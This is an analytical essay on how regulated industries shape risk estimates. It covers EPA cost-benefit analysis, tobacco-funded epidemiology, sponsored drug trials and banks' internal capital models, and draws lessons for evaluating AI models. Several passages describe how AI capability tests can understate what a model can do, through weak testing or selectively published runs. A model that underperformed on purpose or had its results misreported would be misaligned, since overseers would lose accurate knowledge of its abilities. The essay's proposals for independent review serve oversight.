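Ackerman and colleagues tested cost-benefit analysis on three older decisions, including the one on leaded petrol, by asking what it would have recommended with the information available at the time. Their clearest example is vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. In 1974, after several workers had died of a rare cancer, OSHA cut the permitted exposure to a small fraction of the old limit. It considered the cost but did no cost-benefit analysis.

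Ackerman and colleagues calculated how many deaths the rule would have had to prevent for its benefits to equal OSHA's estimate of its cost. At the values economists placed on a life in the 1970s, it would have had to prevent about one in seven workers in the industry from dying of vinyl chloride exposure every year. Discounting at the 10% rate common at the time, to allow for the years cancer takes to develop, raised the figure to the entire workforce every year. Even if the rule had cost only a quarter of what OSHA predicted, the undiscounted figure would still have been about one worker in 28.

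The third case, a plan to build two dams near the Grand Canyon, fits the argument less well. An analysis by the RAND Corporation helped persuade Congress to reject the dams by finding that nuclear power would be slightly cheaper. Ackerman and colleagues count this as a failure because RAND greatly underestimated nuclear costs, and the figures available six to eight years later would have favoured the dams. That is fair, but any method would go wrong with a bad forecast of nuclear costs.

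The test is also limited because it used three decisions that people now regard as successes. It could reveal good policies that cost-benefit analysis would have blocked, but not bad ones that it would have prevented. A collection assembled by the economist Richard Morgenstern has the opposite slant, because it was meant to show what EPA's economists had contributed. Yet Ackerman and colleagues judged that cost-benefit analysis was crucial to the decision in only two of the collection's twelve cases, both about lead.

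### Missing benefits and overestimated costs

The finding that EPA left important benefits out of 80% of its analyses comes from *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019). Sinden began with the 52 major EPA rules that OIRA finished reviewing between October 2002 and September 2015, most of which had an expected economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Sinden removed two rules issued jointly with other agencies, one that EPA never completed and four that loosened existing requirements, leaving 45. Sinden relied on EPA's own descriptions of unmeasured effects rather than judge their size. The 80% were 36 of the 45 analyses, though in nine of those 36 EPA had hedged its description with a word such as "potentially".

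In more than two-thirds of the analyses, EPA gave a lack of time, money or other resources as a reason for leaving benefits out. Other agencies may do worse. Sinden cites a study by Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of 106 major rules from across the federal government. Agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. Masur and Posner are more hopeful than Sinden that agencies could fill the gaps, partly by making reasoned guesses.

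It is less clear how often the missing numbers changed a decision. In most of Sinden's 45 cases, the benefits EPA could value already exceeded the costs. In 15 they fell short or might have, and in eight of those EPA had described the missing benefits as important. EPA still adopted all of these rules. The sample contains only finished rules, so it cannot be used to count the others that an agency weakened or never proposed because it could not value their benefits.

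Sinden's study also found that 15 of the 33 analyses of air rules put a value only on the reduction in fine particles, and in another four, particles accounted for at least 99% of the total measured benefit. Fine particles are small enough to travel deep into the lungs, and their health effects have been studied far more than those of most toxic chemicals. Fifteen rules targeted toxic air pollutants such as mercury, but in 13 of them EPA put no value on reducing those pollutants. Most of these rules had measured benefits only because the equipment that catches toxic metals also catches particles. An official who stopped counting particles could therefore remove nearly all of the measured benefit from many air rules.

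Critics also say that agencies overestimate costs. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predictions for 28 rules with later studies of their actual costs. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three, which appears to support the critics. But for EPA and OSHA rules, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution control were often accurate, and those that were wrong were about as likely to be too low as too high.

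The totals were often too high because the rules led to less pollution control than the agencies had expected. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install a $1 million filter, but only 60 do. The cost is $60 million instead of $100 million, but the rule also prevents less illness, so the agency has overestimated the benefits too. But Harrington and colleagues found that agencies consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which let firms look for the cheapest way to comply. They tested the government's forecasts, so we can't tell from their study whether the companies' own forecasts were worse.

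### What EPA stopped counting in 2026

In January 2026 EPA announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The announcement came with a final rule for new gas turbines, which generate electricity for the grid, factories and data centres. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) says that the agency's past estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. EPA will still report emissions changes in tons, and says it will resume using dollar values once it is confident enough in the modelling.

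Some of EPA's reasons have merit. For smaller rules, it had often estimated benefits by multiplying the tons of pollution avoided by a national average benefit per ton. A ton released upwind of a city does more harm than a ton released in a desert, so the average can be badly wrong for a particular rule. EPA also questions whether cleaning the air further has measurable benefits where pollution is already below the national standard.

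In *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, Milford, an engineer who has served on EPA's Science Advisory Board, replies that these are reasons to report the uncertainty. Milford notes that the agency's 2024 proposal for the same turbines gave a low and a high estimate, based on studies of 1.6 million adults and 68.5 million older Americans. Large recent studies have also linked fine particles to early death at low concentrations, with no apparent safe level.

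EPA treated uncertain costs differently from uncertain benefits. It lacked the data to estimate what improved combustion controls would cost on smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different technology and acknowledged that the result was probably too high. It still published the costs in dollars, to three significant figures, but gave no estimate of the benefits because they were uncertain. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, also criticizes this inconsistency.

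The turbine rule may have done little harm compared with the standards already in force. EPA estimated that it would save operators between $6 million and $87 million over eight years, depending on the discount rate and how many efficient turbines they built. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and particles, would be slightly higher in the first year and slightly lower by 2032. Milford objects that the final standards were weaker than those EPA proposed in 2024, and that the agency set a precedent.

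EPA soon used the same approach for power plants. On 24 February 2026 it repealed the stricter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions that it had adopted in 2024. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, compares the two analyses. In 2024 EPA had estimated costs of $790 million over ten years, health benefits of $260 million from lower particle and ozone pollution, and climate benefits of $130 million. In 2026 it estimated that the repeal would save companies $670 million, but put no figure on the lost health or climate benefits. It estimated that mercury emissions would be 23% higher in 2030 and 2035 than under the 2024 rule but, as in 2024, put no dollar value on the harm from mercury.

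Milford describes two more examples. EPA's final standards for municipal waste incinerators were weaker than those it had proposed in 2024, but it did not estimate the lost health benefits. EPA also proposed looser controls for plants that sterilize medical and other products with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. For that proposal, it estimated the industry's savings but not the health benefits of lower exposure.

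### Did weaker rules require missing numbers?

Officials left the mercury rule's estimated benefits out of their 2026 repeal analysis, but the repeal would have shown a net saving even with them included. In 2024, EPA had valued the benefits it could quantify at $390 million, about half the rule's cost. It adopted the rule anyway, partly because the law required it to take account of better control technology and partly because it believed that the unquantified benefits of reducing mercury were significant. Leaving out the $390 million in 2026 only made the case for repeal look stronger.

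EPA justified that repeal with a different number, its 2020 estimate that toxic metals other than mercury from any coal-fired plant raised a person's risk of cancer by at most 0.3 in a million. In 2026 it reasoned that when the remaining cancer risk is below one in a million, further controls are necessary only if they are cheap. Hart-Curran notes that earlier administrations, including President Trump's first, had kept the review of health risk separate from the review of technology. Opponents argued that the law does not allow EPA to merge the two. The low risk estimate helped justify a weaker requirement, but it covered only cancer caused by those metals, not the heart and lung disease caused by particles that the same filters catch.

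In other cases, the missing numbers made a large difference. In 2017, EPA wanted to repeal a rule protecting wetlands. According to Sinden, it cut the rule's estimated benefits by 85% to 90%, mostly by declaring that it could not quantify benefits it had previously valued. As a result, the estimated benefits no longer exceeded the costs, although nobody had found that the wetlands were worth less.

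The sums are much larger for the power plant climate standards that EPA repealed in September 2026. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost are worth more than twice what EPA says the repeal will save, even before counting climate damage. The estimate comes from an outside model with its own assumptions about electricity demand, but a moderate error would not close a gap this wide. An agency that had to present both figures together would have to explain why it was choosing a net loss.

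### The method and the people who control it

Officials who wanted weaker rules have repeatedly left the benefits out of cost-benefit analysis, which they would have little reason to do if the method always favoured industry. People who had spent decades developing the method were among those who objected. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped create the government's system for valuing risks to life, told Newsday that giving no value to lives saved was unprecedented and would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental rules. Milford notes that even Project 2025, the policy blueprint for President Trump's second term, assumed that agencies would keep comparing costs with benefits.

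The 2026 change also shows a limit to Livermore's safe harbor. Standard methods can protect an agency from White House reviewers who want a weaker rule, but they offer much less protection when the agency's own leaders abandon those methods. Courts may still object. Revesz's *Destabilizing Environmental Regulation* reports that during President Trump's first term, courts consistently struck down attempts to repeal rules by counting only the savings to industry. But the weaker rule may apply until the lawsuit ends.

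However, official hostility does not explain the benzene and asbestos cases. The agencies' leaders wanted strict rules, but courts stopped them because the law required the government to prove more than it had. Hostility also does not explain why EPA, under presidents of both parties, put no dollar value on reducing most toxic air pollutants. These problems come from a lack of evidence and from rules that make the public bear the consequences.

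Estimates of well-measured harms, such as those from lead and fine particles, have supported strict rules, and officials who wanted weaker ones had to dispute the estimates or leave them out. The record therefore doesn't show that quantification always weakens protection. But when a harm is poorly measured, the regulated company benefits if the government has the burden of proof or treats a missing figure as zero. Whoever decides which figures are too uncertain to include can then determine the result without changing any of the others.

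## Health rules: what happens when companies produce the evidence

Government economists produced most of the figures in the environmental disputes, but in health regulation, companies often run and pay for the studies. They can therefore influence a risk estimate long before a regulator sees it. Tobacco is the best-documented case, because lawsuits forced cigarette makers to release millions of internal documents. In some, executives and their advisers explained what they hoped to gain from rules about risk assessment.

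### A standard of proof set above the risk

In 1992 the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen, which gave governments a reason to ban smoking at work. Such bans cost cigarette makers a lot of money. *Second hand smoke and risk assessment* (Hirschhorn and Bialous, 2001) quotes an official at Philip Morris, an American tobacco company, who noted in 1994 that the quit rate rises from 5% to 21% among smokers in smoke-free workplaces.

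Philip Morris responded partly by trying to change what counted as proof. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology"*, studied the company's internal documents and found that it had promoted its own version of the Chemical Manufacturers Association's "good epidemiological practices" through lawyers and public relations firms. *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), a summary from their university, UCSF, describes seminars on these standards in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. Philip Morris was connected to all of the seminars, though they appeared independent.

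Bero writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that one of the company's standards would have had policymakers disregard any relative risk below 2.0. A relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who aren't, so 2.0 means that exposed people get the disease twice as often. *The Science for Profit Model* gives relative risks for second-hand smoke of about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the standard would have excluded both.

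A relative risk of 1.3 can still mean many deaths if the disease is common. Suppose heart disease kills 100 of every 10,000 unexposed people over some period, and 130 of every 10,000 people exposed to smoke. If 10 million people are exposed, the smoke kills 30,000 of them, and a regulator following the rule would count none of those deaths. The regulator would also dismiss the forecast described earlier, in which AI raised the chance of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 0.4% even with safeguards in place, because that is a relative risk of about 1.3.

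Epidemiologists have reason to be careful with small relative risks. People who live with smokers may also be poorer or eat worse, and that alone could produce a relative risk of 1.2. But researchers can measure such differences, and they can look at other evidence, such as what the smoke contains and what it does to animals. Ong and Glantz object that the industry's approach ignored all evidence except the epidemiology. The approach was also aimed at a large European study of passive smoking that the International Agency for Research on Cancer was then running. In 1998 that study reported a 16% increase in lung cancer risk for non-smokers married to smokers, a relative risk of 1.16. With a cutoff of 2.0 in force, that result could not have affected policy.

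Hirschhorn and Bialous found that in 1993 Philip Morris was paying $25,000 a month to the Institute for Regulatory Policy, whose head, Thorne Auchter, had once run OSHA. In 1994 Auchter sent OSHA a ten-page statement on the need for good epidemiology practices, without mentioning who funded the institute. One strategy document described EPA's credibility as "defeatable, but not on the basis of ETS [environmental tobacco smoke] alone", so the company linked its complaint to other industries' disputes over dioxin, asbestos and pesticides. Hirschhorn and Bialous had only the documents that litigation had made public, which are good evidence of what the company planned but weaker evidence of what it achieved.

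The tobacco industry's campaign seems to have caused delay. The EU had not adopted the epidemiology standards by late 2000, and Bero, in a chapter published years later, knew of no adoption since. In the United States, the industry defeated EPA's assessment in court in 1998 on procedural grounds, and doubts about the assessment's validity lasted until 2002. Tobacco companies also helped bring about two American laws. One lets outsiders demand the data behind federally funded studies, and the other sets quality standards for information that agencies publish. Bero points out that industry-funded research is exempt, so a company can reanalyse the government's evidence of harm while keeping its own data private.

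From 1996 the tobacco industry cited the 16 Cities Study to argue that people breathed less secondhand smoke at work than at home, so workplace restrictions were unnecessary. Using company, agency and court records, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, found that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had originated the study and controlled the research throughout, as part of a plan to stop OSHA from regulating smoke.

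The study's comparison averaged workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't. If half of all workplaces have no smoke and the other half have 10 units of it, the average is 5, which looks better than 8 units at home. But a smoking ban would affect only the workplaces with 10 units, so even accurate measurements could have supported the wrong conclusion. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) used the same data in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, a reply to Roger Jenkins, who co-wrote the study. They concluded that smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

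### Making impact assessment compulsory

After watching Philip Morris's campaign, British American Tobacco (BAT) decided to try to change the procedure for making rules. In *Working the System*, Smith, Fooks and colleagues (2010) reviewed almost 6,800 documents, identified 714 as relevant and interviewed 16 people, half of them current or former European Commission staff. They found that in the mid-1990s BAT began a campaign to make risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis compulsory for all new EU rules. BAT's managers expected this to prevent bans on smoking in public, because a government would first have to prove that second-hand smoke was harmful and that a ban would bring significant health benefits.

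BAT's consultants warned that the plan could backfire, because environmental campaigners might take over the new procedures and a formal assessment might confirm that second-hand smoke was dangerous. BAT went ahead, apparently hoping to influence the method enough to avoid this. A campaign with known links to tobacco was unlikely to succeed, so BAT worked through the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, and recruited oil, chemical and drug companies.

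In 1997 EU governments added a protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam telling the Commission to consult widely before proposing laws and to keep the burden on businesses and others as small as possible and in proportion to the goal. An internal BAT document called this "an important victory". Smith and colleagues conclude that BAT and its allies fundamentally altered EU policymaking.

The documents prove BAT's motive, but its influence is less certain. The EU had used a weak form of business impact assessment since 1986, and the main European employers' federation already favoured cost-benefit analysis in 1995. The British government, which proposed the protocol, was also sympathetic. The protocol did not mention cost-benefit analysis, so BAT's staff had to read that requirement into it. People who describe their own lobbying campaign also have a reason to exaggerate its success. Up to 2010,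 tobacco companies had delayed EU tobacco laws by complaining about inadequate impact assessments, but they had apparently not stopped the laws or weakened them much.

Chemical companies had more success in the 2000s when they fought REACH, an EU law meant to make manufacturers supply safety data for their chemicals. Industry groups hired so many of the consultancies with relevant experience that the European Commission struggled to find an independent one. One of its departments hired Arthur D. Little, which was already assessing the law for the German chemical industry. The firm used the same methods for both clients and estimated costs 300 to 600 times as high as the Commission's most conservative figure. Critics recognized that the industry's studies exaggerated, but Smith and colleagues believe the studies still influenced officials and helped the industry weaken a requirement to replace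 the most hazardous chemicals.

This is a more likely danger for AI than a secret campaign like Philip Morris's. Few organizations can test an advanced model for dangerous capabilities. If developers are their main customers, a regulator seeking a second opinion may get the same methods and the same answer.

### How much funding changes the result

The tobacco documents can't show how much funding affects research in general. To measure that, researchers compare studies of the same question and check whether the results vary with who funded them.

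Bero describes an extreme example, a 1998 study that compared review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. The odds that a review would find passive smoking harmless were 88 times as high if the tobacco industry had sponsored it, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 477. If one in ten independent reviews had reached that conclusion, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about nine in ten sponsored reviews did. Neither the quality of a review nor peer review made a clear difference to its conclusion.

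Bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, is a closer parallel to AI testing because the companies' scientists ran experiments as well as reviewing other people's. The chemical imitates the hormone oestrogen, and scientists disagree about whether small doses do harm. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, counted 115 published studies of low doses in animals. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported significant effects, but none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. Reviewers at Harvard, with funding from the American Plastics Council, looked at only 19 studies and judged the evidence weak.

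A count like this cannot show which group is right. Vom Saal's own laboratory had reported low-dose effects, and academic scientists may find it easier to publish an effect than a lack of one. In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies* (2009), Tyl, who directed some of the criticized studies, defended the use of experiments that follow official testing guidelines. The argument continues, and *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) calls for criteria to decide which studies a risk assessment should rely on.

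Vom Saal and Hughes also made more specific criticisms, which readers can check without knowing who funded the studies. Many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat unsuited to research on oestrogen, and some industry-funded studies ignored their positive controls. A positive control is a group of animals that receives a substance known to have the effect. If those animals don't react, the experiment could not have detected harm from bisphenol A either, so a negative result is not evidence of safety.

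An AI developer can make the same mistake when it tests whether a model could help someone make a virus. If the testers give the model poor instructions, too little time or no access to software tools, it may fail a task a determined attacker could get it to do. A suitable positive control would be another model known to have the ability. If that model also fails, the test is too weak to show that the new model is safe.

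The largest body of evidence on funding comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers. These papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or medical device were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 sponsored ones out of 100 would. There was too little evidence on side effects to show a difference.

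The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A reviewer who checks only whether a company followed good procedure could therefore miss the bias.

The Cochrane figures could simply reflect companies paying for trials of drugs they already expect to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) ruled this out for antidepressants and antipsychotics by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs with different funders. The manufacturer of Effexor funded 14 trials of it against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that others funded. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer had paid for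 the trial, and its chance of being the best drug in the trial rose from 39% to about 67%.

A company can get a favourable result by comparing its drug with a weak rival, giving the rival drug at too low a dose, measuring several outcomes and emphasizing the best, or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Oostrom found that companies do choose worse comparison drugs. When Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs, differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain the gap, but unpublished trials explained most of it.

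In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. Registration makes a missing result much easier to notice. The effect of sponsorship was significantly smaller afterwards, though other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

### Medicines: the company's trials, the regulator's analysis

Drug approval works even though manufacturers run most of the trials that regulators rely on, so company funding does not always make evidence useless. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes these trials usable as evidence by controlling what happens before and after them. A company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. It must send the FDA its plans before testing the drug on people, and it can agree on the main outcome and the statistical analysis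 with the agency before the large trials begin. Afterwards, the company hands over data on individual patients, which FDA statisticians use to repeat the analysis.

*Reporting bias in medical research* describes how the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials, which involved over 12,000 patients, with the journal articles about them. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that suggested the drug had worked. Someone reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

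Both figures came from the same companies and the same trials. The FDA's was more accurate because its reviewers had the complete list of trials and did not rely on the manufacturer's account of the results. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* also says that the review process left companies less room to manipulate the analysis. This is strong evidence for Revesz and Livermore's view that a competent reviewer can correct for a firm's bias, at least when the reviewer has all the evidence.

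Regulators need the complete list of trials because a company can repeat a trial until one succeeds by chance. Suppose a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in any one trial. If the company runs two trials, the chance that both succeed is 1 in 1,600. If it runs ten and submits the best two, the chance that both of those are successes is about 1 in 40. A regulator that knows about the other eight would not be misled by the two submitted.

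The system still has serious gaps. Most doctors relied on the journals when prescribing and did not learn what the FDA knew. Trials also tend to miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it will kill none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial. Even a fairly common harm can go unnoticed for years. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

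Oostrom estimates that regulators would approve about 10% fewer psychiatric drugs if they properly discounted sponsored results. The calculation is rough and assumes regulators don't already allow for the bias. It probably overstates the problem at the FDA, because most of the bias came from trials going unpublished, and the FDA sees many of those trials.

### What AI developers could borrow from drug trials

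An AI developer preparing to release a model is like a drug company that isn't subject to most of the FDA's controls. The developer usually chooses the tests, how often to run them and which results to publish. It can generally release the model without a regulator's approval. The Future of Life Institute found that developers also rarely get an independent review.

Registering tests in advance would be an easy first step. The developer would state which tasks it will use, what tools the model will have, how many attempts it will get and what score will trigger more safeguards. Otherwise the developer can keep testing until it gets a convenient score. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at a capability threshold, so that each round of tests is equally likely to put it above or below. After five independent rounds, there is a 97% chance that at least one will put it below, and the developer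 could publish only that result without falsifying anything.

The equivalent of patient-level data would be the full record of what the model did in each test, and enough access for outsiders to repeat the tests and try harder ones. A reviewer could use the record to see whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the software kept crashing.

These controls would make test scores more trustworthy, but regulators would still learn less from them than from drug trials. An antidepressant trial measures whether patients get better, which is what the regulator wants to know, but a test of a model's virology skills measures only one step towards an epidemic. The rest of the risk estimate would still depend on judgement.

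Nobody has published internal documents showing that AI developers set out to distort risk assessment as the tobacco companies did, and several developers acknowledge in their safety frameworks that AI poses severe risks. But sponsored drug trials passed the usual quality checks and still favoured the sponsor, so a developer's good faith does not guarantee a reliable estimate.

The FDA gets such detailed data mainly because a company that withholds it cannot sell its drug. Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission less leverage, because a developer that fails to win the exemption can still sell its model.

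## Banking: letting firms' own models set their safety requirements

Since the late 1990s, supervisors have let large banks calculate part of their own capital requirement, whereas a drug company has to persuade a regulator that its evidence is good enough. If a bank's approved model gives a lower estimate of risk, the bank may hold less capital. This is the closest precedent for letting an AI developer's risk estimate determine which safeguards the developer needs. Researchers can also test the banks' predictions against the number of borrowers who defaulted.

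A bank's owners supply its capital and take its losses first. They often prefer to supply less capital, partly because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, which shifts some of the cost of a failure to other people.

### Why supervisors trusted the banks' models

The first international capital rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, sorted bank assets into a few categories with fixed risk weights between 0 and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight and held capital worth 8% of the total. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital whether the borrower was financially sound or close to failing. Weaker borrowers paid more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer them.

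In 1996 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes bank capital rules, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for market risk, the risk of losses on assets they trade. In 2004 the committee published Basel II, which extended this approach to loans. A bank that knew its borrowers well could now hold less capital against loans to safe borrowers and more against loans to risky ones. The committee also hoped that banks would manage risk better if their capital requirements depended on measuring it.

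Banks could use their own models only under certain conditions. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes those conditions in Germany, which introduced the system in 2007. A bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor examined the model before approving it. After approval, the bank could not move individual loans back to the old rules, and it had to check the model against actual defaults every year. The Basel II text from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also set temporary floors, which kept a bank's total requirement from falling below 95%, then 90%, then 80% of the amount required under the 1988 rules.

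Building the models was expensive, so the committee set the formula to require slightly less capital on average than the fixed weights did. Even so, only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied applied to use it, though those 45 made about half of the loans.

### From a default probability to a capital requirement

The formula for company loans appears in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). With its terms slightly rearranged, it is:

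K = { LGD × N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ] − LGD × PD } × [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b)

- K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan.
- PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year.
- LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted during a downturn.
- N is the standard normal distribution function. N(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is no higher than x.
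- G reverses N. For example, G(0.999) is about 3.09, because such a variable stays below 3.09 in 99.9% of cases.
- R is the correlation, a measure of how strongly the borrower's fortunes depend on the wider economy. It equals 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)). R is therefore close to 0.24 for the safest borrowers and 0.12 for the riskiest, with a reduction for smaller companies.
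- M is the loan's maturity in years, and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)² controls how much extra capital a longer loan needs.

For a one-year loan, the final fraction equals 1 and drops out. The rest of the formula estimates how much the bank would lose in an extremely bad year. It assumes that a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below some level, which G(PD) calculates from the default probability. It also assumes an economy so bad that only one year in 1,000 would be worse. N gives the share of similar borrowers that would default in such a year.

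For a large company with a default probability of 1% and a loss given default of 45%, R is 0.193, and the formula predicts that 14% of such borrowers would default in the terrible year. The bank would lose 45% of each of those loans, or 6.3% of the total lent. The formula subtracts the average yearly loss of 0.45%, which the bank should already cover from interest and money set aside for bad loans. This leaves a capital requirement of about 5.9% of the loan.

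If the bank instead estimates the default probability at 0.5%, R rises to 0.213 and the predicted default rate in the terrible year falls to 9.8%. The requirement is then about 4.2%. On a €100 million loan to the same borrower, the lower estimate frees about €1.7 million of capital.

For a risky borrower, lowering the estimate by the same half a percentage point, from 10% to 9.5%, reduces the requirement by only about 0.3% of the loan. A bank that wanted to save capital would therefore gain most by slightly understating the risk of borrowers that already look safe, where defaults are rare and errors are hard to notice.

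The regulator sets the formula, the correlation and the one-in-1,000 standard. The bank always supplies the default probability, and under the "advanced" version of the system it also estimates the loss given default and the amount the borrower will owe. The Basel Committee chose such a strict standard partly to allow for mistakes in the banks' estimates, but the formula still assumes that the default probabilities are right on average.

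### German loans under two sets of rules

In Germany, the banks' approved models underestimated defaults in every year from 2008 to 2012. Behn and colleagues found this by using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million to compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults. An earlier version of the paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

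That period included a severe recession, so a shortfall alone would not prove much. The later version has a better test. Supervisors approved one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and others still under the fixed weights. The bank estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected its capital.

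Behn and colleagues compared different banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default within a year. Some of the loans were already under the new rules, so the estimate counted towards the bank's capital requirement, while others were still waiting for approval to move to those rules. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they counted. Correcting them would raise the capital requirement on a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. The recession cannot explain the gap, because the banks were assessing the same firm in the same year.

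The gap between predicted and actual defaults was widest for the borrowers that looked safest, as the shape of the formula would suggest. Behn and colleagues divided nearly 238,000 loans under the new rules into four equal groups by the bank's estimate. The capital figures below are percentages of the part of each loan not backed by collateral.

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required using the estimate | Capital required using actual defaults |
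|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5% | 14.3% |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. About €24 billion of that comes from the group that looked safest.

Other comparisons also point to incentives. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates of default probability for the same firm in the same year. So did banks that earned more of their income from lending, for which the capital requirement on loans mattered most. But the larger banks in the group understated default probabilities less than the smaller ones, which fits this explanation less well. Behn and colleagues suggest that large banks may have had other ways to reduce their requirements.

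The interest rates are harder to explain as innocent error. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans under the new rules and 7.9% on the others, and the difference persisted among loans to the same firm. A bank that believed a borrower was safer would normally charge it less. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment records and could do so for only about 11,800 observations, but in those cases the banks seem to have charged for risks that they left out of their reports to the supervisor.

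The problem was concentrated in new lending. Loans that banks made in the year after the reform had a shortfall 0.8 to 1 percentage point larger than loans from the year before. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new rules, a change that a supervisor would have noticed. One possible reason for the larger shortfall in new loans is that credit models take some inputs from human judgement, such as the quality of a firm's managers, so a loan officer can leave out an unfavourable impression without changing the approved model. AI evaluations leave similar room for judgement, for instance when a tester decides whether a model's failed attempt at a task was close enough to count as a warning.

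### The same pattern in other banks

Behn and colleagues cite three studies that support their findings in other settings. In one, Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked at syndicated loans, in which several banks jointly lend to one company. These banks hold pieces of the same loan, so they should report similar risks. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risks.

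Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng studied trading instead of lending. Banks measure trading risk by value at risk, a loss they expect to exceed only rarely, usually on one day in 100. Begley and colleagues found that after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk more often in the next quarter. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, adds that in their data, banks with larger trading operations in 2006 understated their risk more over the following years.

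The best-known case is that of the "London Whale", a trader at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. In January 2012, while the office was exceeding its limit on value at risk, it switched to a new model, and its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The office's trades went on to lose about $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee later reported that another of the bank's risk measures had shown a possible $6.3 billion loss in a year, and that a senior risk manager had dismissed the result as "garbage".

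JPMorgan's own review found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look calmer than they were. The mistake may have been honest. But an office has little reason to look for errors in a model that has just brought it back under its limit, whereas it would have checked the formulas if the model had doubled its reported risk. Such selective checking can bias an estimate even if nobody intends to deceive. An AI developer could make the same error by investigating every test result that threatens a release and accepting the ones that don't.

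### Explanations other than manipulation

Banks also use bad models by mistake. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, recalls that in August 2007 Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that, according to its models, should each happen once in 10¹³⁵ years. No bank would choose a model that wrong to save capital. The models assumed that market returns follow a bell curve, an assumption that fails in a crisis.

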